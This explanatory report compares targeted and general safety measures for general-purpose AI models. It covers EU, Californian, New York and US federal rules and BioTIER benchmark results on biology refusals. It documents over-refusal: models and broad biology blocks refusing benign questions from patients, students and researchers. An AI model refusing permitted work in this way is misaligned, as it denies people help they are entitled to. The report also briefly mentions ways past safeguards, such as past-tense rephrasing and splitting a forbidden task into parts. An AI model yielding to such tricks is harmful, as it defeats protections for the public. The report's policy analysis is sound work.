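# Targeted and general safety measures for general-purpose AI models, and how to preserve beneficial capabilities

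## What targeted and general safety measures are

AI safety measures are steps that developers and governments take to keep AI models from causing harm. They range from training a model to decline certain requests to keeping it off the market. A targeted measure aims to reduce one specified risk, such as help with building a biological weapon, without affecting other uses of the model. A general measure restricts a whole subject, group of users or model, regardless of the individual request. For example, a chatbot's refusal to explain how to obtain a live dangerous virus is a targeted measure, while a refusal to answer any question about viruses is a general one.

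Choosing between targeted and general measures is hardest for models that serve many purposes. A hospital, a school and a software firm may all depend on the same model, so a restriction meant to stop one bad actor affects all three.

### Basic terms

A *general-purpose AI model* can do many kinds of tasks, and developers can build it into many products. The same model may answer homework questions in a chatbot and sort patient letters in a hospital's software. The EU's 2024 AI Act makes this a legal category. The definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, and excludes models still in research or prototyping. The *provider* is the company or body that develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, for money or free of charge. If a hospital uses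 a product based on a GPT model, for example, the model's provider is still OpenAI.

In the same law, *systemic risk* means a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. For instance, a model skilled in virology could help many people at once work towards a weapon. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), in which more than 100 experts synthesise the research, instead uses the term for harms that come from the way AI changes society, such as effects on the labour market. Providers' legal duties depend on the EU meaning.

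A *safeguard* is a measure meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm, such as a filter that stops a chatbot from giving out the recipe for a nerve agent. Safeguards are hard to design because much harmful knowledge is *dual-use*, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against.

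*Uplift* is the extra help a model gives a person beyond what they could get from other available sources. If a beginner with a search engine fails at a laboratory procedure and a similar beginner who also has a model succeeds, the difference is uplift. If both succeed, the model added little, even if its answers look alarming. Estimates of uplift quickly go out of date. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant help overall with virology-related laboratory work. However, so many participants in both groups failed that the trial had limited power to detect an effect. By August 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. The two findings rest on different methods, and the second is a company's assessment of its own model, so they do not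 measure a trend. Still, the trial's result is not a reliable guide to current models.

Many safeguards rely on a *safety classifier*, a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and can stop the main model from responding. Classifiers err in two directions. A *false positive* is a harmless request that the safeguard blocks, say a patient's question about her own blood test. A *false negative* is a harmful request that it lets through, for example a request for a weapon recipe phrased as a question about history. (This is less far-fetched than it sounds: Bengio and colleagues report that researchers got past models' safety training simply by putting harmful requests into the past tense.)

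Even a small error rate can mean many false positives, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose that one biology question in 100,000 is dangerous and that a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It will then block about 1,000 harmless questions for each dangerous one it receives. Providers also deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, such as a student's question about how vaccine makers grow a virus. This band of requests is called the *safety margin*. To soften the effect, a provider can use a *fallback*, which passes the blocked request to a less capable model, such as last year's, instead of refusing it.

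*Over-refusal* occurs when a model or its safeguards decline requests they should answer, such as a teacher's question about what a high-security laboratory is. *Capability loss* is broader and covers any drop in a model's usefulness to legitimate users that a safety measure causes. It can happen without a refusal. For example, a model whose developers have suppressed its knowledge of virology may give a vaccine researcher a wrong answer. *Trusted access* is a programme that gives vetted people or organisations a model with some safeguards relaxed. A poison-control centre, for instance, might verify its identity and then use a model without the toxicology filter.

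### Five respects in which a measure can be narrow or broad

Safety measures range from targeted to general on several scales: the subjects they cover, the users they apply to, the stage at which they act, the level of capability at which they start to apply, and how long they last.

The subject is the most familiar of these. In BioTIER, a set of 542 test questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Marshall and colleagues sort biology into three sets, and a measure can cover only the smallest or all three. The smallest contains the topics with the most catastrophic potential, such as protocols for obtaining live high-risk pathogens or ways around the checks on orders for synthetic DNA. The second contains research with notable potential for misuse, including general methods of virus engineering. The third contains ordinary biology and basic questions about risky topics, which the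 researchers say a model should never refuse.

A measure can also apply to all users or only some. Marshall and colleagues would open the second set to verified scientists with institutional oversight, and close the first set to everyone except researchers who test whether the restrictions work. To make such distinctions, a provider must know who is asking, which most chatbot providers don't need to know for any other purpose.

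The stage at which a safety measure is applied limits how precise it can be. While a model is in use, a classifier can judge each request separately. Measures taken during training are less precise because they affect every user. If developers remove virology papers from the training data, the model lacks that knowledge even for vetted users. Bengio and colleagues also find that filtering training data seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Release decisions are the least precise, since withholding a model prevents all its uses. Providers cannot always choose the most precise measure. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it without the provider's classifiers, so the provider has to rely on measures taken during training or at release.

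Safety measures can also depend on how capable a model is. Many companies have made what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments, under which they add specified protections if testing shows that a model can meaningfully help novices make and use a biological weapon. The lower the capability threshold, the more models it affects, from a few leading ones to almost all. Protections can therefore differ greatly between one company's models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that biology questions that trigger a fallback on Fable 5 do not do so on Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less dangerous in that field. In the BioTIER tests, likewise, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41% of the questions it should have refused, while eight configurations of the larger Claude models refused more than 90%.

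How long a safety measure lasts gets the least attention. Knowledge that developers remove in training stays gone unless someone trains it back in. A classifier is easier to change, and Anthropic narrowed the very broad biology block on Fable 5 within about two months of launch. Users may not notice such changes, so a hospital that tests a model in May could be working under different restrictions in July. When Marshall and colleagues repeated their tests on four leading models after some weeks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct refusals had risen from 45.5% to 73.5% and GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67% to 52%.

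A measure can be broad in any of these respects and narrow in the others. A temporary block on all biology in a company's most capable model is broad in subject but narrow in capability level and duration. Permanently deleting one family of weapon recipes from every model's training data is narrow in subject but broad in capability level and duration. Calling either measure simply "targeted" or "general" hides the part that a critic would object to.

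### One question under four measures

Suppose someone asks a model how snake venom makes a person's blood pressure collapse. Venom contains toxins, which are poisonous substances that living things produce, and their effects on the body are a standard topic in medicine. Scientists also developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from components of snake venom, according to Anthropic. The person asking might be a nursing student, an emergency doctor treating a snakebite, a chemist looking for new drugs or, very rarely, someone who wants to poison another person.

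Under a ban on all biology, none of them gets an answer. The provider gains most. It can put the ban in place quickly and needs no experts to decide where to draw the line. Rewording a question does not help users get around the ban much, because a reworded question about venom is still about biology. The public gains protection against dangers that nobody has thought of yet. The student, the doctor and the chemist all lose. The poisoner loses little here, since a pharmacology textbook explains the mechanism just as well. The ban would hinder him more if he next asked for practical help that no textbook gives.

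With a short list of blocked topics, all four people get an answer, because the list doesn't cover how a venom works in general. Three of them benefit, and the fourth, the poisoner, learns almost nothing he could not have looked up. But nothing stops him if he goes on to ask about a danger the list omits, or splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps, and the people who bear that risk are outside the conversation. The list also blocks the few legitimate users whose work involves the topics on it.

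A fallback sends the question to a weaker model. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says Anthropic does this with many toxicology questions on its Fable models. The nursing student will probably not mind, since an older model can explain blood pressure well. The doctor may not mind either, unless the case is unusual. The chemist is worse off, because the stronger model is worth having for tasks like redesigning a venom component into a drug. The poisoner also gets the weaker model, so how well the fallback protects the public depends on how safe that model is.

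An exemption for verified clinicians can only relax one of the other three measures. Adding it to the short list doesn't change the response to the venom question. If it is added to the ban, the doctor can get an answer at the bedside, provided that she applied for access before the patient arrived. The ban still blocks the student, the chemist, and any doctor whose clinic has no paperwork that the provider recognises. The exemption also gives the poisoner a new way to get an answer, by borrowing a password or forging a credential. Marshall and colleagues list both problems and add a harder one, which is that a provider can check a person's identity far more easily than their intentions.

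### The two opposing worries

The EU's Code of Practice for model providers endorses both targeted methods that keep beneficial capabilities and, in the next recital, precaution where the science is incomplete. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the text.

Broad safety measures could hinder science, medicine and defence more than they hinder attackers. Software security is the clearest case, because defenders looking for flaws to repair use largely the same methods as attackers looking for flaws to exploit. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad restrictions could slow the spread of defensive tools and so weaken national security. Attackers can switch to open-weight models, which they can run offline without oversight, while a hospital's security team is more likely to stay with the restricted product. In biology, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%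 of the dangerous questions in the BioTIER test, the highest rate among the 52 models tested, but it answered only 76.3% of the benign ones, while most models answered over 98%. Its wrong refusals were concentrated in questions close to the boundary of risk, so the figure does not mean that it refused a quarter of everyday biology questions. The figure also does not measure how valuable the missing answers would have been to the people who wanted them.

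People who distrust narrow measures point out that these cover only the dangers someone thought to list. A general-purpose model has too many possible uses to test them all before release, and Bengio and colleagues doubt that safeguards can be relied on against "unknown unknowns" in more capable systems. Over-refusal is also easier to find and correct, because many users complain about it, whereas a missed route to a biological weapon may go unnoticed until someone uses it, and the harm may be irreversible. On this view, a broad block can even benefit users, because it lets a provider release a model for all other purposes while it develops a more precise safeguard.

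Nearly every developer missed one theme among the highest-risk topics in BioTIER, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety. Most of the 52 models answered every question in that theme, and it accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous questions that the four strictest models wrongly answered. This supports the concern about unlisted dangers, but it also complicates the case for broad measures, because those four models missed the theme despite refusing many harmless biology questions, more than most other models did.

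## What current law asks of model providers

As of December 2026, the EU and California require developers of the most capable AI models to assess severe risks and report how they manage them. New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. None of these laws prescribes a technique for reducing a risk such as biological weapons. Training a model to refuse a few topics and blocking biology altogether can both be lawful. The laws also don't require providers to measure how much useful capability their safeguards remove. The closest thing to such a duty is a sentence in the preamble to a voluntary European code. The US federal government relies on voluntary cooperation.

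### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models of every size. Providers must document how they built and tested the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its "capabilities and limitations". A hospital software firm could argue that a block on most biology questions is one of these limitations. Even then, the provider would only have to disclose the block, not justify or narrow it.

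Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would; assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents; and secure the model and its hardware against intruders. The article doesn't list dangers or methods, so "mitigate" can mean a classifier, a change to the training data or a decision not to release.

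Article 51 applies these extra duties to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A provider can try to rebut this presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. In a set of questions and answers, the Commission describes systemic risks as those of the most advanced models "at any given point in time", so the covered group should shift as the technology improves, although the threshold changes only if the Commission amends it.

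The threshold depends on the amount of computation, not on how dangerous the model is. A model whose developers removed all virology from its training data crosses it at the same point as a model that excels at virology. The provider of the first model may have less risk to mitigate, but it still has to evaluate and report.

### Enforcement and the power to recall a model

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

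According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may also request that a provider comply with its basic duties, implement mitigation measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine.

The Commission can ask for mitigation only after it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. The clause on restriction and recall, the broadest measure, has no such condition. It is limited only by the vaguer phrase "where necessary and appropriate", which opens the paragraph and applies to every request. A provider facing a recall would probably argue that it is unnecessary because a filter on one class of user requests would be enough. The provider may be able to make this argument early, because the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules, can open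 a structured dialogue before the Commission makes a request.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. It left Articles 51, 53, 55 and 93 and the fines for model providers unchanged, and enforcement against those providers began on time.

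The amendment settled the status of codes of practice, which providers can use to show that they comply. Under the original Article 56(6), the Commission could approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU. It has lost that power and now only publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate. According to Recital 41 of the amending regulation, codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. So a provider that follows a code has good evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still find that it broke the law.

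The same regulation added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It applies to finished systems, not the underlying models, but it can still affect model providers because many also run an image generator or a chatbot.

The ban is an example of a targeted legal measure. Unless a system is intended to make such material, its provider breaks the rule only if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards, from cleaning the training data to filtering outputs, but does not require any particular one. It adds that the ban should not stop providers from developing the capability to generate images, and that medical uses such as anatomical simulations fall outside the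 ban if the person depicted consents. The legislators could be this precise because they were banning a recognisable output. Help with a biological weapon is harder to define because much of the knowledge is dual-use.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten commitments for providers of the most capable models. Independent experts chaired the drafting. The commitments bind only the companies that sign. A company that does not sign must still meet Article 55 and show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

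A signatory first writes a framework that describes how it will manage systemic risks. Then, before it puts a model on the market, it must identify the risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must reduce them and repeat the process.

*Identifying the risks.* Four risks are compulsory for every signatory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
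- loss of human control over a model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The signatory must also look for other systemic risks, using incident reports and what it knows about similar models. This only partly addresses the worry that targeted measures miss dangers nobody has listed, because the search is limited by the skill of the people who carry it out.

Signatories analyse the risks by testing the model and then estimating how probable and how severe the harm would be. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to look for unexpected behaviour. Suggested methods include human uplift studies and surveys of what other models on the market can do.

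*Deciding what is acceptable.* For each compulsory risk, the signatory defines measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. A tier might be "gives a novice meaningful help with growing a dangerous virus". The signatory must justify its choice of tiers and include what the Code calls a safety margin. In the Code, this term means an allowance for error in the risk assessment, not a band of blocked requests. The assessment could be wrong, for example, because testers failed to bring out everything the model can do or because users later find a way round a safeguard. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory may not proceed until it has dealt with the problem, if necessary by restricting or withdrawing the model.

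Measure 5.1 gives eight examples of safety mitigations, including filtering the training data, monitoring and filtering requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. The rest are less concrete, such as giving other companies tools to reduce the risk. A signatory can choose any of these or something else, as long as the result is "appropriate", which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". What is appropriate also depends on how the provider releases the model, so an open-weight model needs protections that still work after someone downloads it.

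For each model, signatories send the AI Office a report that justifies its release and describes the safeguards and their limitations. The report must list the topics on which the model should refuse instructions. A regulator can see from this list how broad the provider intends refusals to be, but not how many harmless questions the model refuses in practice.

A provider whose new model reaches the virus tier above could block a short list of laboratory protocols or all of biology. Either would satisfy the Code if it held up against attack, but blocking all of biology would probably be easier to defend because it leaves fewer ways around it. The provider would list biology among its refused topics and explain why the remaining risk was acceptable, but it would not have to find out how many vaccine researchers had lost a useful tool.

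The rules also treat later changes unevenly. Signatories must update the report when they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. Narrowing a biology block could undermine that case, and the provider would then have to finish a new assessment before making the change. Widening the block would not normally weaken the case, so the provider could cover it in the next regular update, which is due at least every six months for a company's most capable models.

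Principle (c), on proportionality, does little to correct this. It concerns how closely a provider must examine a risk, and especially how much detail it must document and report, with less paperwork for lower-risk models. It has no test for weighing the risk a safeguard removes against the benefits the safeguard also removes.

### The legal force of principle (f)

The sentence on beneficial capabilities is in principle (f), which concerns innovation in AI safety. The signatories recognise that advancing the state of the art includes developing targeted methods that address risks while maintaining beneficial capabilities, such as "mitigating biosecurity risks without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". They also acknowledge that these methods take more technical effort than less targeted ones. The word "unduly" implies that some loss may be justified.

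Principle (f) is weak as law. It is a recital, part of the introduction that explains a text's purpose, and its verb is "recognise", whereas the commitments and measures state what signatories "will" do. The Code is voluntary, and its objectives state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. None of the ten commitments repeats the point about beneficial capabilities or requires measuring capability loss. Where a commitment is unclear, principle (i) refers readers to the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, which favours caution over usefulness.

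A provider that chose a narrow filter over a ban can still cite the sentence to show that precision is a recognised aim and not a sign of carelessness. The sentence could also gain force indirectly, because Principle (a) suggests that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. If targeted methods became standard among leading providers, the AI Office could ask a company that still blocked all biology why it had fallen behind. A critic could also argue that a ban on all biology is more than is necessary, since the Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Both arguments would depend on the narrower method being about as safe as the ban.

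The Code (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to give independent evaluators access to both the released model and the version with the fewest safeguards. This access provides some of the information needed to measure capability loss. An evaluator could ask both versions a set of ordinary biology questions and count the useful answers that the released model no longer gives. The Code doesn't require this measurement, only a comparison of the systemic risks with and without safeguards.

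### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes duties to publish a framework for managing risk, disclose more about how the developer sets its thresholds for catastrophic risk, and report safety incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also lists transparency reports and protection for whistleblowers.

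The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed in one of these ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
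- by escaping the control of its developer or user

The statute's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than an AI model, which works as a simple uplift test. Pharmacology textbooks explain how snake venom lowers blood pressure, so a model creates no catastrophic risk under the statute by explaining this. The developer may still block the question.

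SB 53 lets developers choose their own safeguards but requires them to describe their approach in a framework and follow it. The California Assembly's committee analysis called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. A developer that included a limit on over-refusal in its framework might therefore be bound by it, though nothing requires such a limit.

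The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) mentions proportionality only in its introductory findings, as the Code does with principle (f). The findings state that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". They do not mention the benefits that may be lost by taking such care.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a broader law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended law closely follows California's, with a few important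 differences.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that New York's amended act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. The act requires large frontier developers to publish safety protocols. The original version defined those developers by their spending on computing. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that lawmakers agreed to replace this test with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* notes that both states require developers to explain how they set thresholds for "catastrophic risk". Neither state prescribes particular safeguards or requires developers to report how much usefulness their models lose because of them.

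New York differs most in supervision. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act, and the department can make further rules. If its rulemaking power extends that far, it could ask developers for information that the statute does not mention, including figures on over-refusal. The office can also accept federal standards for incident reporting in place of the state's own. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

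### The federal order of June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals only with cybersecurity. It directs agencies to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and to help choose those partners. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence for new models. On 3 August 2026, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official had confirmed the voluntary framework was complete but had given no details of its contents.

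The order does not mention that safeguards can make models less useful, but it does include measures to give defenders access to capable models. The Department of Homeland Security must help agencies and critical infrastructure operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which is meant to deter attackers without limiting the models' capabilities.

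| Rule | Whom it covers | Risks it names | Does it prescribe a technique? | Does it address lost usefulness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | All providers of general-purpose models; extra duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Systemic risks at EU level, with no fixed list | No, but it requires testing, including simulated attacks | No; "limitations" must be disclosed to companies building on the model |
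| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Signatories whose models have systemic risk | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation, and others the signatory finds | No; eight examples | Only in principle (f), without a duty |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risk from weapons help, autonomous attacks or crimes, or loss of control | No | No |
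| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers with models in New York | Catastrophic risk | No | No |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Developers that volunteer | Advanced cyber capabilities | No | No, but it promotes access for defenders |

### Whether federal law overrides the states

No federal statute currently overrides the California or New York law, so a developer in California should treat SB 53 as binding. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reviewed federal attempts to override state AI laws on 29 November 2026. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade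 Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

Congress could change this. A pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already regulate risk transparency and incident reporting, so the bill's effect on them could depend on how "new" is interpreted. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed a different approach on 19 November, under which federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast points out that someone would then have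 to decide which state laws count as "more protective". That would be hard to decide for a state rule limiting over-refusal, which would protect patients and researchers but might require a provider to loosen a safeguard.

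## Deciding which knowledge and tasks to restrict

Under all of these laws, providers choose what their safeguards cover. They usually start with a fear too vague to act on, such as "someone might use the model to make a biological weapon", which is not specific enough to train a classifier on. The provider's staff first have to turn it into a scope, a list of subjects and tasks to restrict. To do this, they name the actor and the harm, find the tasks in which the model gives uplift, ask what the actor could get elsewhere, and list the legitimate work that depends on the same tasks.

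### From a feared harm to a list of tasks

Security specialists call the early part of this work threat modelling. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how members of this industry body, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, do this. Analysts can start from a catastrophe and ask how a model might contribute to it, or from something the model does well and ask how someone could misuse it. Good threat modelling usually combines the two. The resulting scenario should specify both an actor and a harm. For example, people of low or moderate skill may want to make known chemical weapons, or highly skilled people may want to develop new biological ones.

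The tasks a provider has to restrict depend on which actors it is worried about. A novice needs explanations, and help when a procedure fails. An expert has less use for either, but might gain a lot from a model that predicts how a genetic change will alter a virus. If the provider is worried about a well-equipped laboratory, the tasks it has to restrict are largely the same ones that other well-equipped laboratories carry out. In 2025 Anthropic blocked only certain weapons-related tasks on Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. By the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic was no longer certain that a narrow block was enough, because it had become concerned about well-resourced actors and its models had become better at real scientific work. It therefore launched Fable 5 with the broad biology block, which still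 covered virology, toxicology and molecular design after Anthropic narrowed it in August.

Deciding which kind of attacker to consider involves some guesswork. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that experts disagree about how seriously to take attacks by lone individuals. The paper converts the results of capability tests into estimates of risk, using past cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. Without such an estimate, a provider that knows its model is good at biology still doesn't know how likely anyone is to do harm with it.

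The next step is to identify which tasks the model helps with. The Belfer Center at Harvard considers lower barriers the most immediate misuse risk, because language models can help people search the literature, reason through protocols and troubleshoot procedures. Researchers use models for the same tasks every day, so restricting every task the model helps with would affect most laboratory work.

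The list of knowledge to restrict gets shorter if it leaves out what people can already get elsewhere. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) built a set of test questions on bacterial threats and kept only those that traditional tools cannot answer. But "elsewhere" can also include other AI models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which one they use. With a post-AI baseline, each new model may seem to add only a little risk while the total keeps growing. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", but says a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead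 with weaker safeguards.

California's definition of catastrophic risk is closer to the pre-AI comparison, because it makes an exception for information available from non-AI sources. A provider could sensibly record both comparisons, using the pre-AI one to see whether AI has made a task more dangerous and the post-AI one to see how much its own restriction currently achieves.

Listing the legitimate work that depends on a task or piece of knowledge is the easiest step to skip, because the law doesn't require it. A novice who wants to spread a known virus gains almost nothing from an explanation of how vaccines work that he couldn't get from a textbook. Patients and students need such explanations, so the provider can leave them open. Help with a failed virus culture may be what the novice lacks, since published methods rarely explain why a particular attempt went wrong. But vaccine makers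 and diagnostic laboratories need the same help, so this task belongs in an access tier open to professionals. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask how to get round the checks on DNA orders, so the provider can refuse everyone except the few people who test those checks.

### BioTIER's three tiers

BioTIER, published by Marshall and colleagues in July 2026, does this kind of sorting for all of biology. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 questions by hand, and expert reviewers had to approve each one by consensus through three rounds of review.

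| Tier | Questions | Examples of topics | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | Evading biosecurity checks; illicitly acquiring controlled pathogens | Only specially vetted people who test whether the restrictions work |
| Dual-use research of concern | 149 | General virus engineering; isolating pathogens from environmental samples | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
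| Related biology | 144 | Immunology; biochemistry; virus life cycles; the history of weapons programmes | Everyone |

"Dual-use research of concern" is a research-policy term for legitimate work whose results someone could readily misuse to do serious harm. Experts are most likely to disagree about this middle tier. Its largest topic, with 32 questions, is isolating live pathogens from samples, which public health laboratories do to track outbreaks. The tier also includes animal models of severe human disease, which drug researchers use. Templates for biosafety paperwork fall in this tier because they could help someone obtain controlled materials. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds rest partly on subjective judgement.

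Sixty of the 144 questions in the bottom tier are borderline ones, harmless but about risky subjects, such as how epidemiologists measure the spread of a disease. Without them, a model could score well by refusing anything that mentioned a pathogen.

### How 52 models responded

Between April and July 2026, Marshall and colleagues asked each of 52 models from ten developers every question ten times. They counted a response as a refusal if a filter blocked it or if it left out the substance of what was asked. Answers that included warnings did not count as refusals. Three small models judged most of the responses by majority vote.

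The rate of correct refusals on the two restricted tiers ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of OpenAI's GPT-5 generation and xAI's Grok reasoning models scored between 65% and 80%, and the best open-weight model, GPT-oss 120B, scored 47.1%. Developers agree on very little about what to refuse, since there were only 10 of the 398 restricted questions that every model refused in at least seven of the ten attempts.

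The strictest models' wrong refusals cluster near the boundary, but not all of them fall there. Sonnet 4.6 refused 33 benign questions in at least seven of ten attempts, and 23 of these came from the border zone. That is 38% of the border questions. But it also refused 10 of the 84 questions on subjects further from the boundary, such as protein engineering and structural biology, or about 12%. A biologist who lost one ordinary question in eight would notice. (With only six questions per topic, the figures for single topics are rough.)

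No model both refused more than 90% of the restricted questions and answered more than 90% of the benign ones. In its May run, Grok 4.20 refused 80.2% of the restricted questions and answered over 95% of the benign ones. It seems to get harder to avoid refusing benign questions as models get stricter.

Gemini 3.1 Pro provides the best evidence that a provider can tighten its safeguards with little effect on benign use. Its rate of correct refusals rose from 45.5% to 73.5% between May and July, while its score on benign questions changed by no more than about two percentage points. Almost all of its refusals in July came from a filter outside the model, whereas none had in May. Gemini still remained more than 20 points below the strictest models, and the rerun does not show that it could close that gap with as little effect on benign questions. Grok 4.20's correct refusals fell by 12 points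 over the same weeks, with almost no change in how many benign biology questions it answered.

Even Sonnet 4.6 answered half the questions on the catastrophe-tier topic that nearly every developer missed. The topic was probably missing from the scope of restricted content, or the developers had described it too loosely for their safeguards to recognise it. Leniency is an unlikely explanation, since the same model refused harmless questions about how pathogens evolve. Marshall and colleagues want developers to converge on a shared definition of dangerous content, but they warn that a uniform approach could leave them all with the same gaps. To counter this, they propose using varied attack tests and regularly revising the taxonomy.

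### What yes-or-no scoring cannot show

BioTIER records whether a model answered, not how good the answer was, so a confident but wrong reply to a dangerous question counts the same as an accurate one that someone could act on. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat the score as an upper limit on the information a person could get, not as a measure of uplift. A weak model that answers every question may be less dangerous than a strong model that answers a tenth of them.

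The combined refusal score also weights every question in the two restricted tiers equally. A model that refused everything in the catastrophe tier and answered everything in the dual-use tier would score 62.6%, the same as a model that refused every dual-use question but answered 149 of the 249 catastrophic ones. The first model would be close to ideal for a provider whose users were all verified scientists, while the second would be alarming. Anyone using BioTIER to judge the scope of restrictions therefore needs the results for each tier and topic.

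The questions are also single prompts, written in English, that don't try to trick the model. A user who splits a forbidden task into innocent parts, or who keeps pressing over a long conversation, might get much further than the scores indicate. For the benign questions, a partly complete answer counts as a success, so the 98% scores may understate how much help a researcher loses.

### Why content alone does not settle the matter

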